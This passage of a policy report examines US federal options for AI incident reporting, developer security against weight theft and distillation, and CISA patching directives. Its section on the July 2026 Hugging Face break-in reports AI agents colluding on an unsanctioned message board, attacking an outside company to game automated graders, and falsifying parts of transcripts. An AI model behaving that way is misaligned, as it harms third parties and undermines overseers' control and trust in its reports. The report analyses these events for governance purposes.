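Supporters of AI reporting under section 705 can rely on its wording, which covers "any person" and mentions reports and record-keeping as well as one-time questions. Congress also defined national defence in the Act to include protecting critical infrastructure. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce argued that the military and its suppliers increasingly depend on frontier models, so the government needs to know who makes them, whether they work reliably and whether a foreign power could steal or sabotage them. By this reasoning, a red-team result is information about a defence supply, like the failure rate of a rocket motor.

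Opponents reply that Congress wrote the section to help the president run a procurement statute, and Biden was not placing priority orders for AI models or paying anyone to build more of them. A study of an industry normally ends, but the proposed reports would have continued every quarter indefinitely. On this view, Commerce was using a survey power to supervise the safety of a new technology, which Congress never authorized it to do.

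No court decided the question before the revocation. The text supports the government's power to ask for reports, including repeated ones, but it is less clear that every question about safety is closely enough related to industrial capacity. A rule would be easier to defend if Commerce asked about theft, sabotage and failures that could affect military users, and left out harms such as bias or misinformation. Section 705 also requires officials to check first that no other agency already has adequate data. The more test results companies voluntarily give CAISI and the NSA, the harder it may be to justify demanding the same results from those companies.

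Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of their tests but not to run any, so even under a valid rule, a company could avoid reporting results by not testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses a risk, the company has a reason to assess it less carefully or not at all. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessment. It is harder to say whether the president could impose those requirements without Congress, perhaps through emergency economic powers, than whether he can ask for existing results.

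If the Defense Production Act lapses, the government could still use the Federal Trade Commission's narrower power to require reports. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has no expiry date, lets the commission order companies to file annual or special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. This power is better suited to collecting yearly reports on internal models than to obtaining urgent warnings.

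### CIRCIA, the cyber incident law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a general federal duty to report incidents. Congress told CISA to write the detailed rule, and companies have no duty under the Act until that rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. It sent the final version to OMB for review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). In National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), lawyers expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

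Under the draft, a covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report, and the government can then go to court, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

The draft applies to companies that operate in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and are too large to count as small businesses. AI development is not one of the sectors, but information technology is, and CISA read the sectors broadly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore almost certainly be covered. A small laboratory might not be, although the draft also covers some companies regardless of size, including certain suppliers of information technology to the federal government.

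It is less certain which AI incidents CIRCIA covers. An incident must actually jeopardise an information system or the information on it "without lawful authority", and it must be substantial. The theft of a frontier model's weights should qualify as a serious loss of confidentiality. A model giving a hospital wrong doses probably would not qualify, because nobody has compromised a computer system. The Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications probably falls outside the law too, unless it got into a system without permission. CIRCIA therefore covers AI security much better than reliability.

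### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model drove most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

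OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

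Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for a way to fool the test's automated scoring instead. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

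The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

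One commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong called for the level of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, and said this concern had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

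### Who had to tell the government

No general federal law required either company to tell any agency about the incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) confirms that no federal rules require reporting on internal models or incidents. Some narrower duties exist, such as the requirement that defence contractors report incidents affecting certain sensitive Pentagon information, but neither company has said that the intruding agents reached such information.

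Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement anyway, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to a Reuters story carried by Fox Business, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

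Suppose CISA's draft rule had been in force that summer and both companies were covered. The 72-hour limit would have produced these deadlines:

| Event | Date | Report due to CISA under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds that agents in an earlier run had gained administrator-level control of an internal system | 5 July | 8 July, if the compromise was substantial |
| Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 16 July | 19 July at the latest |
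| OpenAI receives an alert about agents in its research systems | 19 July | 22 July, if the alert justified a reasonable belief |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | None for the harm to Hugging Face |

The earliest deadline falls on 8 July, three days before the main intrusion into Hugging Face began. A report that day might have prompted CISA to ask whether it was safe to continue the tests, which OpenAI had restarted on 7 July. But OpenAI could have argued that a contained problem in a research system was not substantial. The company has since said that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

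The last row shows a different weakness in CIRCIA, which requires a report from the company that suffers an incident, not from the company whose model causes it. OpenAI would have had to report the damage to its own systems, but Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Timing could also be disputed. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July that its agent was the source, but according to OpenAI's technical report, it found the evidence on 20 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. If a legal deadline depended on when a developer had a "reasonable belief", a four-day disagreement could determine whether the developer had reported on time.

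State laws might not have required a report of the break-in either. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The other applies when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Writing in July, they thought the break-in might not meet all those conditions.

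The findings about falsified transcripts, published a month later, strengthen the case that deception took place. OpenAI counters that the agents were trying to fool automated graders and that there is little sign they wanted to deceive people. Either way, investigators needed weeks to establish facts that the state laws treat as conditions for the first report. An incident law should therefore base the reporting duty on something a company can see immediately, such as an agent entering a system without permission.

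### What an order could create

Trump could order one federal office to receive AI incident reports and pass them to the agencies that need them. CISA is the natural choice because it is already building a reporting system for CIRCIA. The order could have CISA forward security incidents to the FBI and NSA, and behavioural failures to CAISI. The order could also use NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response", and Emil Michael's committee in the Super Intelligence Force could draft the details.

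The order could ask for a short notice within 72 hours and a fuller report after the company has contained the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence so that engineers don't have to stop fixing an emergency to write about it. The fuller report should cover how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and which safeguards the company had switched off. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agency could then ask for the log every quarter, including near misses.

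If Congress keeps the Act in force, the president could tell Commerce to propose a rule under section 705 that makes reporting compulsory, but that power suits quarterly reports better than urgent ones. CIRCIA provides stronger authority for urgent reports. CISA could issue guidance explaining when the theft of weights or an intrusion by a company's own agents counts as a substantial incident. It should not add a wholly new duty to the final rule, because courts can strike down requirements that the public had no fair chance to comment on.

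Internal models need separate treatment. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype behind most of the July activity, so the 30-day access period in EO 14409 would never have begun for it. Covino and colleagues propose clarifying that the order's voluntary framework applies when a company starts using a model internally. Trump could do this by amending section 3.

An order could also create an investigation board. In 2021, Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board under the Homeland Security Act to review ordinary cyberattacks. Officials and private experts examined major incidents and published their findings, but the board could not compel testimony, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Trump could use existing authority to establish a similar board for AI. It could examine only what companies agreed to show it, and its members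 would need computing, security clearances and time. The METR investigation took three people six days on site and still left out much of what happened.

Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board subpoena power. A board created by the president would have to rely on agencies that already have such power, such as CISA under CIRCIA or the FTC. This reliance might deter companies from speaking freely to the board, especially since the FTC has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

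### Cost, secrecy and liability

Companies would probably raise the same objections to AI reporting that they raised to CIRCIA. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that commenters asked CISA to cover fewer companies, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal requirements. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that officials had given alignment "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Without alignment, a developer could have to report one incident to CISA, the Pentagon and several states, each with a different form and deadline.

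CISA put the cost of the whole rule at more than $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is roughly $8,000 for each of about 316,000 covered organisations over about a decade, and the government bears part of it. An AI rule for 15 or so very large developers would cost far less in total. The cost objection is therefore weak for frontier developers, as long as they can send one report to one office, though it is persuasive for small companies.

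Keeping the reports secret is a more serious problem. Reports on unreleased models and the protection of their weights would be very useful to a foreign spy, and a single federal office would hold them all. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA tool that held chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken data. Officials could reduce the risk by leaving technical details with the developer and inspecting them there. Section 705 restricts the publication of confidential answers, and CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom of information requests.

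Companies also fear that a frank report will become evidence against them. Congress addressed this in CIRCIA, which bars regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of its report and bars plaintiffs from using the report as evidence in court. A victim could still sue using the same facts if they learned them another way. An executive order cannot create protection from lawsuits, because only a statute can require courts to exclude evidence or dismiss a claim.

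Trump could use two existing statutes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share data on threats and software flaws. Industry groups say the Treasury's new vulnerability clearinghouse depends on the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The act too expires on 11 December 2026. It probably does not protect an account of why a model ignored its instructions, unless the account also describes a security threat.

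The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 has no expiry date and may be more useful. If a company voluntarily gives CISA information about the security of critical infrastructure, the Act exempts that information from public release and limits its use in civil lawsuits. An order could require CISA to accept AI incident reports under the Act when the incident threatens critical infrastructure. These protections do not apply to reports the government compels, so a company might tell CISA more under a voluntary scheme than under a compulsory one.

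## Protecting AI developers from theft and intrusion

A company that reports a stolen model can warn others, but the thief still has a working copy. In NSPM-11, Trump told the national security agencies to help developers prevent such thefts, though he did not tell any agency to set security rules for developers in general.

### Weights, outputs and insiders

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards and train it further for other purposes. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws, and that a stolen model designed to automate AI research could speed up China's AI development.

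People can distil a model without breaking into the developer's servers, so better security for the weights doesn't prevent it. They open accounts, send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The resulting imitation is usually strongest in the areas they asked about.

Insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access, can steal weights or pass on research methods and plans. Such research can be sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

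### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had used intermediaries to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies said that Moonshot, for example, had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

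The agencies accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. They object to its scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. American companies have done something similar to each other. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report.

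The agencies' further claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development is harder to establish. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't go on sale until later in 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. This may be a drafting error, or the agencies may have been referring to later versions of V3. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

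The agencies recommend, but do not require, that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they learn with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Developers can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get unreliable answers without knowing why. The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 treats some undisclosed steering of a model as deceptive, so a developer that follows this advice would be wise to disclose the practice in its terms.

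The government could also punish the distillers. The think tank IAPS suggests considering the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, and sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. That act concerns significant thefts of trade secrets, so to use it officials would have to argue that answers a company sells to its customers can reveal a trade secret. That case is much harder to make than one against someone who copied the weights.

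### An arrest at OpenAI and an intrusion at Anthropic

On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. He has pleaded not guilty. The charge concerns intercepting conversations, and the complaint does not say how he might have intended to use any recordings, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI discovered the device, called in the FBI and fired him. The company found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

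*Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the room was often used for meetings on government work, product plans and strategic decisions. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American AI or keep up with it. He may be right, but prosecutors have not yet proved even that the engineer planted the device.

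The same month, a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, said the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

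Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

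The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside testers by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have commercial reasons for their accounts, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, including to three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

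Nobody reported stolen weights in either case. Anthropic's weights seem to have been better protected than its office software, but a foreign intelligence service could still learn a lot from internal messages, such as which employees to approach.

### What NSPM-11 offers to willing companies

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The White House text lists what the partnerships may include:

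- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which friendly testers attack a system;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The word "may" makes every item optional. Officials could comply by sharing threat reports with two companies and doing nothing else. Companies can also decline to participate, and a law firm's commentary on Mondaq describes the effort as voluntary.

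The government has published some of its threat information and advice. The September advisory made intelligence about distillation public. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October for companies that train or test AI agents. These include giving agents as little access as possible and assessing risks before starting a training run. The agencies also warn that model weights could be stolen another way, by an agent that copies them without being told to.

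There is much less public evidence of actual partnerships. The NSA's AI Security Center, which section 4(c) gives a role, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page invites companies to become partners but names none. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency was talking to leading developers, but he was describing its efforts to get access to their models. He did not name the developers.

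Some partnerships may be older than the memorandum. In September 2024, an NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was already forming a few partnerships with leading AI companies to share what it knew about foreign states targeting AI. The agencies may well have met the October deadline in secret, partly by continuing that work. But they have not publicly announced any joint exercise, vetting scheme or data-centre project under section 4(c), so there is no public evidence that they have delivered most of the list.

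Vetting is probably the hardest item to deliver. The government usually investigates people because they need a federal job or access to classified information, and most AI researchers need neither. Section 4(c) creates no new power to investigate them, so officials would have to rely on consent and existing authority. Employers can look into a person's conduct and foreign ties, but laws against national-origin discrimination prohibit them from turning away everyone from a particular country.

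### Whether a federal standard covers the weights

No general federal rule specifies how private developers must protect their model weights. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report on data centres, found no separate effort on cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres. The baseline practices due under section 5(e) of NSPM-11 are for national security agencies.

Defence contractors must protect sensitive Pentagon information on their systems, and cloud services need a security authorisation before agencies use them. But these rules cover systems that handle government data, so they may not apply to the computers where a company trains a model or runs it for the public. Congress went further in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which told the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for its AI contractors. These requirements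 bind a company only if they are in a contract it signs with the Pentagon, and it is unclear how far the Pentagon has got in developing them.

Rosen and Covino argue in *After Mythos* that most frontier developers remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They recommend technical standards for high-security AI data centres and a small pilot to learn what advanced protection costs. They also want the NSA to offer developers the voluntary threat detection it already provides to other industries.

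### Five levels of security

A useful standard has to specify which attackers the protection should stop. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, uses a scale that he and colleagues at the research organisation RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Level | Attackers the protection should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
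| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At level 3, a company keeps the weights on a few systems, strictly limits who can access them and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Much of this is familiar corporate security, though stricter than at most companies.

Level 5 requires equipment and methods that AI companies have not traditionally used. Staff would train and study models on networks with no connection to the outside world. Special hardware would let a model answer questions without releasing its weights. The company would also physically limit how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the connection can carry one megabyte per second, which is enough for more than 100,000 words. A thief who took over the entire connection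 would need about 23 days to copy the weights, and customers would notice that their answers had stopped.

Such measures would slow research because engineers constantly need to examine and alter the weights. They also make no sense for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

### Three ways to make a standard binding

The executive branch could try to impose a security standard through contracts, export licences or its rules for companies that handle classified information (32 CFR Part 117).

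| | Contract conditions | Industrial security rules (32 CFR 117) | Export licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Purchasing law; section 1513 for the Pentagon | Executive Order 12829 of 1993 and the Pentagon's rule under it | Export Control Reform Act |
| Who must comply | Developers that sell to the government | Companies with access to classified information | Developers that need a licence |
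| What they must protect | Whatever the contract covers | Classified information | Items covered by the licence |
| Main costs | Upgrades and outside assessments, probably passed on in the price | Cleared staff and separate secure facilities | Delays for developers and more licensing staff at BIS |

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) propose using federal contracts to set security standards for AI developers. OMB would extend FedRAMP, the security programme for cloud services, to these companies. They would have to meet a low, medium or high standard depending on how agencies used their models, and outside assessors would check them. A company that fell short could lose its authorisation to sell to agencies. The main objection is that developers can avoid the standard by giving up federal sales, and a strict standard makes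 that more tempting. A company can also lose those sales for reasons unrelated to the standard. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, it weakened its own ability to set security terms for one of the leading developers.

The industrial security rules are much more demanding. A company needs government approval to hold classified information, must deal with any foreign control over its business and must run an insider-threat programme. Employees who handle the information need clearances, which normally go only to US citizens. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, which excludes a model that a company built with its own money for the public. The rules would cover a version trained on secret intelligence reports, but not the commercial version. If the government extended the rules to commercial models,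 developers would have to shut many of their foreign researchers out of their main work and could no longer sell the models to the public.

Export licences could carry security terms, such as limits on which foreign engineers may handle the weights and rules for how the company records their access. The Commerce Department would first have to impose a new licence requirement, because it withdrew the one for Anthropic's models in June. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither June directive gives BIS such a task. Even with a new requirement, a company with only American staff and customers would not need a licence.

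Contract conditions are therefore the most practical choice, provided they cover every copy of any model the government buys, including copies that serve commercial customers. If an agency's copy is in a secure facility but an identical one is in a poorly guarded commercial data centre, a thief will take the commercial copy. Trump could order the Pentagon to apply its section 1513 requirements this way, starting at level 3, and tell OMB to prepare matching terms for civilian agencies. NIST could write the underlying standard under its existing authority.

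Level 5 should wait until the technology exists, and section 4(c) already allows agencies to help develop that technology if they can fund the work. Developers that do not sell to the government are harder to reach. Mitch and colleagues conclude that a security standard for all high-risk developers would need new legislation.

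## Defending government networks and critical infrastructure

Even if nobody steals a model, its paying customers can use it to find weaknesses in other people's software. Section 2 of Trump's EO 14409 covers the networks they might attack, including those of federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. Critical infrastructure means services the country depends on, such as electricity, hospitals and banks. Officials can order an agency to repair its software, but under section 2 they mostly offer help to private hospitals.

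### Who can give orders about which networks

| Systems | Who can give orders | How |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies' systems | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Binding operational directives and emergency directives |
| National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or classified information | NSA director | Similar directives |
| The Department of War's other systems | Secretary of War | Internal orders |
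| Cloud services that agencies use | FedRAMP and the agencies themselves | Certification rules and contracts |
| Private hospitals, banks and utilities | Sector regulators, if a statute allows it | Rules; otherwise only advice |

CISA's power to issue directives comes from 44 U.S.C. 3553. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that these directives implement OMB's policies and standards, and that a neighbouring section of the law requires civilian agencies to comply. CISA can also issue emergency directives for urgent threats. Its *Cybersecurity Directives* lists one from April 2024, issued after a foreign state broke into Microsoft's corporate email. The law sets no fine for agencies that fall behind, so OMB and congressional committees have to press them to comply.

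The NSA director has been responsible for national security systems since 1990. In National Security Memorandum 8 (2022), Biden let the director issue directives much like CISA's. EO 14409 did not change this division of powers.

### The three-day deadline

Section 2(c) gave CISA until 2 July to issue directives on defending civilian agencies. It issued the main one, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June. Agencies must now ask four questions about each software flaw:

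- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets at least three of the four criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). Federal deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The least dangerous flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade.

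When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws, about 1% fell under the three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. CISA official Chris Butera therefore hopes the directive will create no extra work overall.

The repair deadlines become compulsory on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether agencies can meet them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, thought the faster pace might be necessary but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage it. Repair rates elsewhere support his doubts. A Verizon report cited by CyberScoop found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median repair took 43 days.

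CISA has already set some short deadlines for individual flaws. In late October, it gave agencies until Thursday the 29th to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A deadline for installing patches doesn't help when no patch exists. The security firm Mandiant found in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. An agency can disconnect the affected machine from the internet, which works for a test server but is much harder for a website where people apply for benefits. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that disconnecting the machine may also give the agency more time under the directive.

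The directive binds private contractors only if their contracts say so, but CISA told agencies to check whether those contracts need changing. FedRAMP made its own new rules on finding and repairing flaws compulsory for all certified cloud services from 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, after which FedRAMP will revoke it (FedRAMP, 2026).

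### The other tasks in section 2

Sections 2(a) and 2(b) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War until 2 July to prioritise the defence of their systems through "appropriate and expeditious action". Trump did not ask for a plan or any other document, so outsiders cannot judge from the order what would count as compliance. The need for action seems real, since *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Anthropic's Mythos reportedly proved able to break into the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours.

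The grant review in section 2(e) was also due on 2 July, but OMB did not have to publish its answer or award any grants. Section 2(f), on hiring cybersecurity specialists, had a deadline of 1 August.

The rest of section 2(c) directed CISA to expand services that improve AI-based defences and to help local authorities and small operators get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". In July, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

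CISA already scans infrastructure operators' internet-facing systems for free if they ask. A rural hospital could sign up for these scans, and it might get early use of a powerful model if officials and the developer chose it as a trusted partner. But a hospital with one technician may be unable to fix the flaws it already knows about, and a better scanner would only add to its backlog. CSIS wants Congress to fund fixing flaws as well as finding them for small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). It also wants companies to release some defensive tools for free.

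### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July, with help from the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan its systems and finds a flaw in an open-source component that thousands of other organisations also use. The bank can report it to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that merges duplicate reports and checks whether the flaw is real. The component's maintainers then get a private warning through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Once they write a patch, Gold Eagle is supposed to send it quickly to agencies and infrastructure operators, starting with the most dangerous flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, stresses that Gold Eagle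 does not replace the existing channels for reporting flaws or active attacks.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration did not name the participating companies, but that Anthropic said it would take part. The White House said that Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request money for it for the 2027 financial year. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, warned that the Carnegie Mellon team lacks the funding for enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months for review, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

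A single store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack a thousand software projects separately if one break-in would reveal the flaws in all of them. The Treasury's own security became a concern in November, when its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, took systems offline after an intrusion. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. The FinCEN intruder is not publicly known to have reached Gold Eagle's data, but a bank may still hesitate to give the Treasury a list of its weak points.

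Confidentiality is another reason for banks to hesitate. The Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and not share them with regulators, but American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* says this promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, worried about banks handing over details of sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them or how they could be used.

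Gold Eagle also depends on Congress renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 before it expires on 11 December. The House included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the Act lapses, the government could still promise confidentiality in Gold Eagle's terms of participation, but it could not promise immunity from lawsuits.

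### More flaws than people can fix

By mid-November 2026, public databases worldwide had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

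Because attackers use such a small share of flaws, defenders can safely postpone most repairs if they can tell which flaws are dangerous. But 1.4% of 100,000 is still 1,400 flaws, and a steady share of a doubled total means attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before.

Repairs are falling behind the discovery of flaws by AI models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found, many of them through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), which puts the fixed share at about 4%. The true share may be higher, because some of the reports may be recent and a maintainer can repair a flaw before anyone updates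 the ledger. Even if it were several times higher, most of the flaws would still be open.

The surge also threatens the sorting CISA's directive depends on. CISA answers three of the directive's four questions for every flaw that has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the shared public list. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI-found flaws are flooding that list and badly reducing its data quality. If an entry is late or wrong, an agency could postpone a repair it should make within three days.

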